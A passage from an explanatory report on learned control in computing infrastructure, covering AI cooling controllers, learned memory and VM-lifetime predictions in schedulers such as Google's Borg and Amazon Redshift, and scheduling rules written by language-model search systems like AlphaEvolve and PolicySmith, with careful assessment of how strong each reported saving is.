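The learned controller's overall score was 18% lower (lower is better) than that of the old PID controllers, though the PID controllers did better in the easiest conditions. Unlike them, the learned controller had been built to minimise this score. It saved only 6% in money. A second version, which directly targeted the temperature of the air reaching the servers, saved about 9%, so roughly a third of that saving came from controlling a more useful quantity. The 9% covers only the server floor, not the chillers and towers. Lazic and colleagues got their controller as far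 as a trial on live equipment, but they call the 9% a potential saving that needs longer experiments to measure precisely.

Luo and colleagues ran a stronger test of BCOOLER. Working with Trane, which supplies building management systems, they alternated daily between BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller for three months at each of two sites. They discarded the first two hours of data after every switch because the previous controller's decisions would still be affecting the plant.

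The evaluation then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, and weighted each group of similar hours by its share of the total time. For example, if BCOOLER saved 15% in cool hours, which made up 60% of the time, and 5% in hot hours, which made up the other 40%, the overall saving would be 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 5% = 11%.

The actual savings were 9% at a university campus and 13% at a building with shops, apartments and a clinic. Trane had tuned its rules before the tests, so the baseline was probably better than an average plant's. But BCOOLER saved less when the weather was warmer and the load was higher, because it had fewer options with the equipment near full capacity. The tests ran in the months between warm and cool weather, so the savings might have been smaller in a hot summer.

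The team also kept fixing the software and retraining the model during the trial, and had no time to test which changes helped. Both trials ran on live equipment, but neither site was a datacenter, where demand for cooling tends to be steadier.

### Unwritten constraints and faulty sensors

BCOOLER had to satisfy 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. The facility managers could easily recognise a bad situation, but they had never needed to write down every constraint mathematically. Some of the constraints they wrote conflicted with each other and left BCOOLER with no permitted action, so it handed control back to the rulebook. In other cases, the rulebook took useful actions that BCOOLER's constraints prohibited. Luo and colleagues went through these cases with Trane and relaxed the constraints that were too strict.

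BCOOLER could guarantee that its actions stayed within the limits set on them, but it could only predict whether later sensor readings would stay within theirs. It sometimes broke the sensor limits, about as often as happened under the rulebook. AI control ended automatically if a violation exceeded a set tolerance or if BCOOLER failed to produce any action, and Trane then had to switch it back on by hand.

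Bad data caused problems throughout. Some sensors got stuck on one value, others reported physically impossible temperatures, and some used different units from the constraints. Automatic checks caught many of these faults. Engineers found others only by watching BCOOLER closely or by investigating why the plant had stopped using it.

BCOOLER learned to compensate for one kind of sensor fault. A sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor in the main supply pipe, so the chiller delivered water at 43°F when set to 45°F. The water in the main pipe only had to stay at or below 45°F, so BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F and got 45°F in the pipe.

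This saved energy, but it works only while the sensor's error stays the same. If a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, the same 47°F setting would produce water two degrees over the limit until a guardrail intervened or BCOOLER's model adapted, and the model retrained only once a day. Luo and colleagues don't report that this happened, but they did see readings jump after a recalibration at one of the plants.

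### Meta trains its controller in a simulator

Meta (2022) warned that a single miscalculation in a live datacenter could cause problems such as power loss, and built a simulator to avoid that risk. Meta's 2024 post *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* explains how the company used the simulator.

Most of Meta's datacenters at the time cooled the server floor with outside air rather than chilled water. Fans blew the air in, and a mist of water cooled or humidified it when necessary. The learned controller set only the amount of air to supply. That amount largely determines how much electricity the fans use, and on hot or dry days it also affects water use, because less air needs less mist.

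The simulator calculates temperatures, pressures and energy use from the building's shape, materials and equipment. Training starts from a real situation in Meta's records, tests different airflows in the simulator and keeps the ones with the best reward. A neural network then learns to choose those airflows. Training isn't limited to the repetitive records, because the simulator can be used to test choices that the old controller never made. The simulator can also cover extreme weather and new buildings with no records yet.

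From 2021, the network directly controlled airflow in one Meta datacenter region. Over the next few years, the supply fans used 20% less energy on average and the site used 4% less water, while temperatures stayed within limits. A fan's power rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so slowing a fan by about 7% cuts its power use by 20%. Meta gives no figure for total cooling energy.

The post includes a graph of the network's airflow setpoint next to the old system's setpoint over the same week. If Meta calculated the 20% by comparing the two, a change in the weather can't explain it. However, the old system based its setpoint partly on temperatures that the network was already influencing, so its setpoint might have been different if it had been in control. Meta doesn't describe any guardrail or fallback.

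By August 2026, Meta had extended the approach to the air-cooled datacenters in its fleet, and Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) says it is no longer an experiment. The controller is therefore probably on by default there, which makes this the broadest use of learned cooling that any operator has described. But the article repeats the pilot's savings and gives none for the fleet. Most of Meta's newest AI datacenters use liquid cooling, which makes an airflow controller less important there.

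### Two server rooms in China

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller entirely on records, as Microsoft did for Teams calls. The records covered 15 months in one room and 20 months in another at a commercial datacenter in China that served a large video website. The researchers didn't use a simulator because they doubted that anyone could build an accurate enough one for a server room. They didn't explore on the live system because the operator would not tolerate experiments that risked overheating.

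These records came from PID controllers and, as usual, lacked variety. To compensate, the team built some physics into the model. Its network links each sensor to the cooling units near it, and training penalises the model if its predictions forward in time don't match its predictions backward. On a test rig with 22 servers, the controller used more energy without this penalty. Some other learned controllers on the rig let the air reaching the servers get too warm, so training on records doesn't by itself make a controller safe.

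The datacenter's operator at first let the learned controller run only four of the 10 or 11 cooling units in each room, then six, and finally all of them. Each command was the average of the network's last five outputs, which prevented sudden changes. Over more than 2,000 hours in 2024, the air supplied to the servers stayed below its 25°C limit.

The team measured the cooling units' electricity use as a percentage of the servers' electricity use. With all the units under learned control, this fell from 4.32% to 3.40% in one room and from 6.04% to 4.85% in the other. Those are reductions of 21% and 20%, but they equal only about 1% of the servers' electricity use.

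The exact savings are uncertain because the two controllers ran at different times. The PID figures come from May, and those for full learned control from October and November. A longer comparison ran the learned controller for two weeks in June and PID control for the following two weeks in July. Two handovers in the autumn provide better evidence, because the ratio fell after the learned controller took over while the server load and the temperature of the incoming water stayed about the same.

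The ratio also leaves out the chillers, pumps and towers that supply the cold water. The learned controller tended to run the fans more slowly and open the water valves slightly more, which could have moved some of the work to that equipment. Zhan and colleagues saw no noticeable change in pump speed or water temperature, but don't report how much electricity the chillers used. Two rooms may also be too small a part of a large datacenter for such a change to be visible. The trial ran on live equipment, and a company that supported the experiments also helped fund the research.

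### How widely does Google's system still run?

In 2016, Google planned to roll out its recommendation system more broadly. Two years later, Gamble and Gao described a system that controlled cooling directly in "multiple" datacenters, but they did not say how many or what share of Google's cooling these represented. The system was apparently on by default at those sites, since operators could leave AI control whenever they chose.

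Data Centre Magazine goes further and describes a deployment across Google's global fleet from 2016. Google's own posts don't support that. Google's current page on datacenter sustainability reports the fleet's PUE but doesn't mention learned cooling control, and neither do the online highlights of Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026). Short summaries like these leave out most engineering details, so the omission isn't evidence that Google withdrew the system.

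The 2016 result remains the industry's best-known benchmark, according to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), which warns that published savings may be a poor guide to what operators could achieve at their own sites. A plant with a fixed setpoint and idle capacity has more to gain than one whose engineers have just tuned it. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* reports that the two companies planned to begin a new trial in July 2026, using predictions of server temperatures to control the cooling equipment. They had no results to report at that point.

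## How did learned predictions change production schedulers?

Most learned systems in production schedulers predict a quantity, such as how long a virtual machine will run or how much memory a job will use, and leave the decision to an existing scheduler. Better scheduling can reduce the number of servers an operator needs. At Google, jobs with learned memory limits left 23% of their reserved memory unused, compared with 46–60% for jobs with limits set by hand. Predicting how long virtual machines would run also raised the share of empty servers by about 4 percentage points for one type of virtual machine. Amazon schedules database queries using predicted running times, but its published gains come from benchmarks and simulations.

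### A cluster of three servers

Suppose a cluster has three servers, each with 10 processor cores and 40 gigabytes of memory. Jobs on the first server use all 10 cores but only 20 gigabytes. The other 20 gigabytes are stranded because no core is free to run another job. Jobs on the second server use 4 cores and 16 gigabytes, and the third server is empty.

A new job needs 4 cores and 16 gigabytes. The scheduler has to choose between the second server and the third, a decision called placement. If it picks the second, the third stays empty, so the operator can switch it off or keep it for a job that needs a whole server. If it picks the third, no server can take a 10-core job until a running job finishes.

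The job's owner chose the 16 gigabytes as a resource limit. The scheduler reserves that much memory whether or not the job uses it. If the job never needs more than 8 gigabytes, half the reservation is wasted. But if the owner had asked for 7, the system might have killed the job for exceeding its limit.

Admission is the decision to start a job now, make it wait or add more servers. Suppose one job needs an hour, five others need a minute each, and only one can run at a time. The six jobs finish after 62.5 minutes on average if the long one goes first, and after 13.3 minutes if it goes last. To run the short jobs first, the scheduler needs a rough estimate of how long each job will take.

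### Decima makes the decisions itself

*Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters*, released in 2018 and presented in 2019, describes Decima, a scheduler that learns its whole policy by reinforcement learning, as Pensieve did for video. Decima has no separate prediction step. It schedules jobs in Spark, a system for processing large datasets, where each job is a set of steps that depend on one another's output. Decima converts this graph of steps into numbers, which a neural network uses to make the scheduling decisions.

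*Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2018) concludes that learning scheduling policies is feasible. The researchers tested their scheduler, Decima, in a simulator and built a working Spark version that they ran on a real 25-machine cluster. Alibaba gave them data from a production cluster, but that doesn't mean Decima ran there. Decima still belongs to the simulation stage because the 25 machines were a laboratory testbed with no customers' jobs.

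Operators' papers on scheduling cite Decima, a learned scheduler, as research. In *Auto-WLM*, Saxena, Rahman and colleagues (2023) wrote that, as far as they knew, no customer-facing database service had adopted a learned scheduling algorithm such as Decima. They work on Amazon Redshift, a data warehouse that adds servers when queries pile up, whereas Decima assumes a fixed number of servers. They also found reinforcement learning complex and hard to get right, so they start with the simplest model that might work.

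### Microsoft's prediction service

In *Resource Central* (2017), Cortez, Bonde and colleagues analysed the virtual machines (VMs) on Microsoft's Azure cloud, including how long they ran, how many VMs customers started together and how much of each resource they used. The system learns these patterns from past VMs and supplies predictions to the software that manages the servers. That software still makes the decisions, so one prediction service can support several kinds of management software. *LAVA*, a 2024 Google paper by Ling, Worah and colleagues, lists VM scheduling and admission control among Resource Central's uses.

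To test one use of the predictions, Cortez and colleagues modified Azure's scheduler to use them when oversubscribing servers, which means allocating VMs more processor capacity in total than a server has. In a simulation that replayed records of real VMs, servers were busier but did not run out of physical resources.

### Autopilot sets memory limits

Owners of jobs on Google's internal cloud usually set memory limits too high, because running out of memory is worse for them than paying for memory they don't use. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that sets the limits automatically. Each job runs as one or more tasks, usually identical copies of a program. The system predicts how much memory and processor time each task will need, using only that job's own history.

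The simpler version of Autopilot uses statistics of recent use, halving the weight of a memory reading every 48 hours. It takes the 98th percentile of these weighted readings for jobs that can tolerate few memory failures, and the recent peak for the most sensitive jobs. It then adds a safety margin, usually 10–15%.

The learned version runs many small models for each job, each with its own safety margin and its own rate of discounting old readings. Each model calculates a cost for every possible limit and picks the cheapest:

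cost = a × (readings above the limit) + b × (readings below the limit) + a penalty for changing the limit

Suppose that of ten memory readings, eight are 4 gigabytes, one is 6 and one is 9. Use made-up weights of a = 5 for each reading above the limit and b = 1 for each reading below it, and ignore the penalty. A limit of 4 gigabytes then scores 10, a limit of 6 scores 13 and a limit of 9 scores 9, so the model picks 9 gigabytes, which has the lowest score. If a is 4 instead, the 4-gigabyte limit has the lowest score, 8, although two readings exceed it. Google's engineers tuned the real weights in simulations, then manually examined the jobs that did unusually badly.

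Autopilot uses whichever model would have performed best on the job's history, with a penalty for switching models. This is an easier learning problem than choosing a query plan, where the log shows only the result of the plan that ran. Autopilot can use a job's recorded memory use to calculate how any other limit would have performed. It can't do this if the limit was so low that the system killed the task, because there is no record of how much more memory the task would have used.

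### Less waste and fewer killed tasks

Rzadca and colleagues compared four groups of 5,000 jobs over a month. With a hard limit, the system kills a task as soon as it uses too much memory, but with a soft limit it does so only if the whole machine is running low on memory. The last column counts the days on which a job lost at least four of its tasks or a seventh of them, whichever was more.

| How the limit was set | Reserved memory left unused | Memory kills per task per day | Days with many tasks lost |
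|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, hard limit | 60% | 0.069 | 862 |
| By hand, soft limit | 46% | 0.019 | 1,059 |
| Autopilot, recent statistics | 31% | 0.002 | 142 |
| Autopilot, learned | 23% | 0.013 | 109 |

Simple statistics had already cut unused memory to 31%, so much of the improvement came from automation rather than learning. The learned version reserved less memory but killed about six times as many tasks as the simple one. The team accepts this because most Google jobs run many copies of a program and can lose one without much harm. The learned version's kills were less concentrated in a few jobs, and it had the fewest bad days. The simple version might be better for a program that runs as a single copy.

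Jobs weren't randomly assigned to Autopilot or manual limits, so those with unpredictable memory use may have stayed on manual limits. Google ran A/B tests only on small groups of jobs, because the owners of large, important jobs had to agree to any change. Better evidence comes from 500 jobs that switched to Autopilot in the same month. The unused share of their memory fell from 75% to 20%, which freed as much memory as 1,708 machines hold. The number of days on which a job had at least one out-of-memory kill fell from 348 to 48. However, this sample leaves out any jobs whose switch failed.

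Autopilot had more trouble with jobs that had no history. On a job's first day, it left much more memory unused than it did for established jobs. Even so, new jobs with more than 1.5 hours of total running time had more memory kills than established ones. The kill rate stabilized after about a week, but unused memory was still above its long-run level after two weeks.

Tighter limits also exposed bugs that spare memory had hidden. One team blamed Autopilot for its memory failures and discovered only weeks later that its own program occasionally wrote outside its allotted memory.

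By 2020, Autopilot was on by default for new jobs and small existing ones, and owners could opt out. The jobs it managed accounted for more than 48% of resource use across Google's fleet, though that figure covers every version of Autopilot, not only the learned one.

### A virtual machine that outlives its prediction

Autopilot can correct a memory limit while a job runs. A bad VM placement is harder to undo, because moving a running VM uses capacity on two servers and briefly disrupts the customer's work. Microsoft and Google have therefore both used predicted lifetimes to group VMs, so that whole servers become empty sooner.

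Suppose a scheduler fills a 64-core server with VMs that it predicts will run for an hour. All of them exit on time except one, which uses 2 cores and runs for a month. The operator can't switch the server off or give it to a customer who needs a whole machine.

If the scheduler relies on its original prediction, it spends the entire month treating the server as about to become empty and avoids placing long-running VMs there. Short-lived VMs probably won't fill the space. In Google's data, 88% of VMs run for less than an hour but use only 2% of the resources. If the other 62 cores stay idle for the remaining 719 hours, one wrong prediction wastes about 44,600 core-hours.

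Even an accurate model will regularly mislabel long-lived VMs as short-lived. If 1% of the VMs it labels short-lived are really long-lived, the chance that a server has received at least one long-lived VM after 70 such placements is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or just over 50%.

Microsoft's Lifetime Alignment algorithm predicted each VM's lifetime once, when the VM started. According to Ling and colleagues, its benefit fell quickly as the predictions became less accurate. Microsoft instead deployed a more cautious algorithm that uses lifetimes only to adjust an existing rule for packing VMs onto servers. In production, this increased packing density, the share of cores in use on servers that aren't empty, by 2%.

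### Google repeats the prediction

Google's model predicts how much longer a VM will run, given how long it has already run. Suppose that of 10,000 VMs with the same description, 9,999 exit after an hour and one runs for 30 days, or 720 hours. The average lifetime is 0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × 720, or about 1.07 hours, so an initial prediction of one hour is reasonable. But a VM still running after two hours must be the 30-day one, so its expected remaining lifetime is 718 hours.

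Real lifetimes are less clear-cut. In one example from Google's data, a VM had an expected lifetime of 0.2 days when it started. After running for a day, it was expected to run for another 4 days, and after a week, another 10.

The model consists of 2,000 small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Its inputs include the VM's size, location, priority and running time so far. Each past VM provides a training example at each of several points in its life. When VMs start, the model identifies 70% of those that will run for more than a week, and 99% of the VMs it flags do run that long. The 30% it misses are the ones that can keep a server from being freed. A combined score for misses and false alarms starts at 0.8, dips because the model has trouble telling very short running times apart, and then rises above 0.9 once a VM has reached 40% of its lifetime.

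Google's cluster scheduler, Borg, uses these predictions through an algorithm called NILAS. For each server with enough room, it calculates how much longer the new VM would keep the server occupied:

delay = max(VM's predicted exit − server's predicted exit, 0)

The server's predicted exit is the latest one among its current VMs, and NILAS recalculates it as they age. NILAS groups delays into bands, so 65 and 85 minutes count as equal. Borg uses the delay only to break ties between servers on its more important goals, such as spreading a customer's VMs across equipment that is unlikely to fail at the same time, so a bad prediction can't override those goals.

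In the example, the predicted time until the server is empty changes from one hour to about a month soon after the stray VM runs past its expected exit time. Borg can then fill the other 62 cores with long-running VMs that might otherwise have kept another server occupied. The stray VM still occupies the server for a month, but most of the server's capacity is no longer wasted.

Under NILAS, any of the new VMs may also run longer than predicted and delay the server's exit again. A second algorithm, LAVA, fills the gaps on a mostly full server with VMs predicted to live about a tenth as long as the server's original ones, so even a large prediction error rarely delays the server's exit. LAVA sorts VMs and servers into four classes: under 1 hour, 1–10 hours, 10–100 hours and 100–1,000 hours. A server that is still occupied at its deadline moves up one class. The server in the example would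 reach the top class after four or five days, if each deadline is near the upper limit of its class.

### What Google measured

Google first tested NILAS by splitting the servers in each of three pools in half and running the new algorithm on one half. The share of empty servers rose by 2.3, 2.7 and 9.2 percentage points. Each point is 1% of a pool's capacity that Google can switch off, move elsewhere or offer to customers who need large VMs.

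In two more pools, NILAS ran on every server, and a statistical model estimated what would have happened without it. The gains were 4.9 and 6.1 points, with 95% intervals of 0.5–9.2 and 1.9–10. In the first of these pools, stranded processor capacity fell by 3% and stranded memory by 2%, but both intervals come close to zero. When Google rolled out NILAS across its fleet for one family of VMs, the share of empty servers rose by 4 points.

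NILAS has been on by default for that family since early 2024. LAVA is still at the simulation stage, though readers could infer from the paper's title and abstract that it runs in production. In simulations of 24 pools, LAVA raised the share of empty servers by 6.5 percentage points, NILAS by 6.1 and a version of Microsoft's Lifetime Alignment by 5.0. Most of the gain therefore came from using lifetimes at all, and repeating the predictions added about one point.

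Ling and colleagues also simulated clearing servers for maintenance by moving the VMs with the longest remaining lifetimes first, so that others could exit before they needed to be moved. This cut the number of moves by about 4.5%, but the simulation used perfect knowledge of lifetimes, so a real model would probably save less.

Repeated prediction is practical only if each prediction is fast. Microsoft ran its models on separate servers, but Google compiled its model into Borg, where a prediction takes 9 microseconds, about 780 times faster. Borg runs most of Google's software, so a separate prediction service would have depended on the scheduler it was meant to help. Because the model is compiled into Borg, each new version goes through the same gradual release as any other code change.

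Even at that speed, checking every VM became a bottleneck in some very large zones. Google now stores each server's predicted exit and refreshes it when a VM arrives or leaves, when the predicted time passes, or after a set interval such as a minute. The model needs retraining about once a month because new workloads appear and old ones change. Monitoring helped the team discover that Borg was calling the model incorrectly in an early deployment.

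### Amazon Redshift predicts how long a query will take

Auto-WLM, the scheduler in Amazon Redshift, uses a small set of decision trees to predict each query's running time and memory use. The model trains on the customer's cluster, using that customer's past queries. Hand-written rules then determine whether the query goes to a queue reserved for short queries, runs on the main cluster, runs on a temporary extra cluster, or waits.

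The rules rely on Little's law, by which throughput equals the number of running queries divided by their average running time. Suppose ten queries are running and take 20 seconds on average, so throughput is 0.5 queries a second. If processor time is the bottleneck, Auto-WLM assumes that an eleventh query will slow the others by a tenth. Adding a query that would normally take 2 seconds brings the average to 20.2 seconds and raises throughput to 0.54, so Auto-WLM admits it. Adding a 60-second query would cut throughput to 0.42, so that query waits. If the model predicted that the 60-second query would take 2 seconds, Auto-WLM would admit it and slow the other queries down.

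The first version of the model often predicted that every query would be short, because most Redshift queries finish in under two seconds and they crowded the long ones out of the training data. Amazon fixed this by storing training examples in separate groups by running time, so that short queries could replace only other short queries.

Saxena and colleagues tested the improved model on 5 million customer queries. For those that took one to two minutes, the median error was 20 seconds, compared with 55 seconds for a simple formula based on the query optimizer's cost estimate. But for queries over five minutes, one prediction in ten was wrong by about 1,000 seconds or more.

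### When a long query joins the short queue

The reserved queue lets short queries run without waiting behind long ones. If the model puts a long query there by mistake, Auto-WLM cancels it after a while and restarts it as a long query. The customer still gets the right answer, but the work done before the restart is lost. In benchmark tests, Auto-WLM restarted 2% of queries this way on a 100-gigabyte database and 5% on a 3-terabyte one.

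Many long queries mistaken for short ones at once could overwhelm the reserved queue and push out queries that really are short. Letting the long queries finish there would also be risky, because the queue gives each query little memory, and a large query that spills to disk can slow the whole cluster. Auto-WLM therefore limits how many queries can use the queue at a time. On the smaller benchmark, the queue cut the 40th percentile of query time by more than 90% but made the slowest query take 20% longer.

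For some queries, such as those that read files outside the database, Redshift has no statistics to base a prediction on. Auto-WLM then uses the 95th percentile of earlier queries of the same type, which is usually an overestimate but ensures that the query gets enough resources. If medium-length queries are saturating every cluster, Auto-WLM falls back to fixing the number that can run at once and always starting the shortest next.

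Saxena and colleagues write that Auto-WLM schedules every query on Redshift. AWS recommends this automatic mode but also lets customers manage their own queues, so Auto-WLM is probably the default rather than compulsory. The published gains were measured on benchmarks, not in an A/B test on customers' queries.

### When is a slower prediction worth the wait?

A new Redshift cluster has no past queries, so Auto-WLM has nothing to train on. Saxena and colleagues expected a model trained across many customers to solve this, but it did significantly worse than the local models because it had no information about each customer's data. Wu, Marcus and colleagues (2024) found such a model useful as a last resort in *Stage*.

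Redshift's predictor, Stage, first checks whether the same query has run recently and, if so, uses its recorded time. More than 60% of Redshift queries repeat one from the previous 24 hours. For other queries, Stage uses a group of small local models. Each gives a predicted time and a margin of uncertainty, and Stage combines those margins with how much the models' predictions differ.

Stage can also use a large neural network trained on many customers' databases. That network takes up to 100 milliseconds, longer than 40% of Redshift queries take to run. It could triple the total time of a 50-millisecond query but would add only 0.3% to a 30-second one. Stage therefore uses it only when the local models are too uncertain and also predict that the query will take more than a couple of seconds. As a result, a long query never reaches the better model if the local models wrongly predict that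 it will be very short.

Wu and colleagues simulated Stage inside Redshift's scheduler, using the 100 databases with the highest bills in each of three regions. Average query time was 20% lower than with Auto-WLM's predictor. They call Auto-WLM's predictor the "prior" one, which suggests that Amazon has replaced it, but the 20% comes from the simulation. These databases probably have plenty of past queries, so the average is weak evidence of how well Stage works on a new customer's first day.

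## When did operators choose readable code over a neural network?

Google chose readable code for Borg, the cluster scheduler from the previous section. The code is a short scoring function written by a language model, and Google chose it over deep reinforcement learning, the approach behind Decima. By May 2025 the function had been running for more than a year, and it recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Facebook made a similar choice in 2019, when it shipped ABRL's linear formula instead of its neural network. Most other results for rules written by language models come from simulators and benchmarks.

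### A search over programs

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that improves a program by repeatedly editing and testing it. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts the system may change, and writes a function that scores each new version.

In each round, AlphaEvolve prompts a language model with an earlier program from its database, along with other past attempts and their scores, and the model proposes an edit. The evaluation function runs the edited program, and AlphaEvolve stores the program and its score in the database for later rounds to build on. The database keeps a variety of good programs because a search that only edits the best one can get stuck. AlphaEvolve used a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to produce many ideas and a stronger model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, to produce occasional better ones.

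The finished system runs only the code, not the language model. But the search fitted that code to recorded data, so the code shares some weaknesses with a neural network trained on the same data.

### The function in Borg

When a job arrives, Borg first finds the machines that can run it. The function then scores each machine from four numbers: the processor capacity and memory that the job needs, and the amounts that the machine has free. Let c be the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The score is:

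score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Borg favours the machine with the highest score, though other objectives also affect the choice. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal, and their sum grows quickly as c and m move apart, so the function mostly penalises placements where the two differ widely.

Suppose a job needs 2 cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 4 cores and 32 gigabytes free, so both shares are 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 8 cores and 20 gigabytes free, so the shares are 0.25 and 0.8 and the score is about −4.6. The function therefore ranks A first. Placing the job there leaves A with 2 cores and 16 gigabytes free. Placing it on B would have left 6 cores but only 4 gigabytes, which would probably have stranded most of those cores.

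A reader can find the function's quirks with a calculator. In the three-server example from the previous section, it scores the empty server at −2.8 and the partly full one at −3.3, so on its own it would use up the empty server. The published version would also divide by zero for a job that requested no memory, which Google presumably handles elsewhere.

### How strong is the evidence for 0.7%?

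The search started from the function Borg was already using. A simulator scored each candidate on historical snapshots of the workloads and capacity in Google's datacenters. The team then tested the best candidate on more recent data that the search had not used, and rolled it out to the entire fleet after it beat the existing function.

Novikov and colleagues report that measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results. On average, the function recovers 0.7% of the fleet's total computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. The baseline was a rule used in production rather than a weak textbook one. Because of these results, the function is on by default.

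The white paper doesn't explain how Google separated a 0.7% change from ordinary workload changes, and it gives no margin of error. It also doesn't report whether any cluster got worse, or describe the monitoring or the conditions for reverting to the old function. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the blog post that announced the system, adds only that the function had been in production for over a year.

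Novikov and colleagues write that the code performed better than deep reinforcement learning and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They give no results for reinforcement learning, so nobody outside Google can check the performance claim. They also call the code's decisions "effectively correct by construction", because the code only ranks machines that Borg has already approved. A bad score can waste capacity but can't put a job on a machine that is unable to run it. A neural network that only ranked approved machines would have the same protection.

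### Google's later uses

Google also trains its Gemini models using a rule from AlphaEvolve that decides how to split very large matrices into tiles for multiplication. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, and a poor choice slows the calculation but doesn't change the answer. The search used half of the shapes engineers had collected from real use and kept the other half for testing. The resulting rule made the operation 23% faster on average than the experts' rule and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This evidence is easier to trust than a simulated gain because the search timed every candidate on real chips.

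Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a follow-up post from May, reports that AlphaEvolve reduced write amplification by 20% in Spanner, Google's distributed database, by refining its rules for merging files. Like Bigtable, Spanner writes data to sorted files and periodically merges them, which means writing the same data again. If customers write 1 gigabyte and the disks write 10, the write amplification is 10, and a 20% reduction would bring it down to 8. Merging less often can make reads slower, but the post doesn't mention reads. It also doesn't state the baseline or how much of Spanner uses the new rules, so their deployment stage is unclear.

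The same post mentions better rules for deciding what to remove from a cache, found in two days instead of months. It calls AlphaEvolve a core part of Google's infrastructure but gives no live results for the cache rules. *Magellan* (2026) applied AlphaEvolve to the rules that a compiler uses to optimise programs. Its experiments ran on Google's internal compiler tools, but they don't show that Google's released software depended on the new rules.

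*We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026) announced that all Google Cloud customers could use AlphaEvolve to run such searches, starting from their own baseline algorithm. No operator outside Google seems to have published a fleet-wide result like the one for Borg.

### Cheap rules from the laboratory

In *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) argue that neural networks can beat fixed rules but are opaque, slow to run, hard to make safe and complicated to deploy. Their system, PolicySmith, instead has a language model write a separate rule in code for each workload.

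PolicySmith was first tried on caches, which keep copies of recently used data and must remove something when they fill up. It generated a function that scores each object, and the cache removes the object with the lowest score. The search began with two classic rules, one that removes the object that has gone unused for longest and one that removes the object used least often. In each of 20 rounds, a small language model wrote 25 candidates, and the two best so far served as examples for the next round. The language model cost about $7 in total for eight searches.

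Each of the eight rules matched or beat every established rule on the recording it was made for. One also beat all the established rules on 48% of the 105 recordings in its collection. But GDSF, a hand-written rule from 1998, had a higher average over the whole collection, so an operator that wanted one rule for everything would have done better with GDSF.

In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, on 11 computer systems problems. In one, a job with a deadline can run on spot instances, cloud machines that cost 60–90% less but can be taken back by the provider at any time. When the job is behind schedule, the best published rule uses any spot instance it can get, and can waste time restarting on machines that are soon taken back. The evolved rule tracks how stable the supply has been and waits if there is time to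 spare. It saved 7% more on average than the published rule and met every deadline. The search took five hours and cost less than $20.

All 11 results come from simulators or benchmarks, and some of the gains made the code faster without improving its decisions. For example, an evolved rule for spreading work across GPUs balanced the load no better than an AI company's private version, but computed its answer in 3.7 milliseconds instead of 19.6. In a database problem, the search only rediscovered the best published algorithm, which the language model had probably seen in training.

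The same group repeated each search three times in a follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), with newer models and two more search systems. On the spot-instance problem, OpenEvolve with GPT-5 scored 11% worse on average than the human design. These searches ran for 100 rounds instead of 400, which may explain some of the difference. Another system, GEPA, beat the human design by 3% with GPT-5 and 6% with Gemini 3. For moving data between clouds, none of the systems matched the human design on average. The best result from a single search can therefore be much better than an engineer should expect from the next one.

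Gains are also smaller when the starting rule is good. *AgentServeSim* (2026) used a simulator to evolve rules for serving AI agents, starting from strong hand-written ones. After 50 rounds, the new rules cut average completion time by 0.5% in one test and 2.8% in another.

### Does code keep its promises?

Supporters of readable code argue that engineers can review it and roll it back like any other software, and that it runs fast. The Borg function has all three advantages because it fits on a few lines, it needs eight arithmetic operations, and Google can restore the old version with an ordinary software release.

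Longer rules are harder to review. PolicySmith's best cache rule is about 20 lines long. It gives an object 20 points for each past use, subtracts one point for every 500 bytes of size, and applies various other bonuses and penalties. An engineer can follow each step but can't tell why the number is 500 rather than 400, except that it scored well. One line also appears to compare the time of an object's last use with a percentile of the objects' ages, which makes sense only if both are measured from the same starting point. Dwivedula and colleagues describe that line as a penalty for old objects. A reviewer can notice such a line because the code is readable, but would have to run a test to find out whether correcting it helps.

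*Vulcan* (2025), a later study of rules written by language models, warns that manual review becomes impractical when a system generates many rules, so the safety checks must be automatic too.

Automatic checks work well for some kinds of fault. PolicySmith also wrote rules for the Linux kernel that control how fast a computer sends data. The kernel's verifier rejects unsafe programs before they run. Of 100 candidates, 63 passed at the first attempt and 19 more passed after the language model received the error messages. The usual faults were forbidden types of arithmetic and a missing check for division by zero. The verifier does not test performance, and on an emulated link the rules that passed used anywhere from 23% to 98% of the available capacity.

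The lifetime model that Google compiled into Borg also offers speed and rollback, so these aren't unique to readable code. Readability is the main advantage that a compiled model can't match, and it is most useful when a rule has few inputs. The Borg function has four, while Google's cooling system uses readings from thousands of sensors. Simplifying can also reduce performance, as it did with ABRL's formula and the linear version of Fugu's predictor.

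### The score shapes the rule

A search for code optimises whatever its evaluation function measures, which is usually an average. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of optimising an average on recorded requests to language models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Requests arrive one at a time, and a rule must accept or reject each one for a batch of fixed size without knowing how many more will come. The baseline accepts requests in order of arrival until the batch is full.

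When the search targeted the average, the language model wrote rules that turned away low-value requests to save space for higher-value ones. This worked on long streams of requests, but on short streams the higher-value requests never came and the space went unused.

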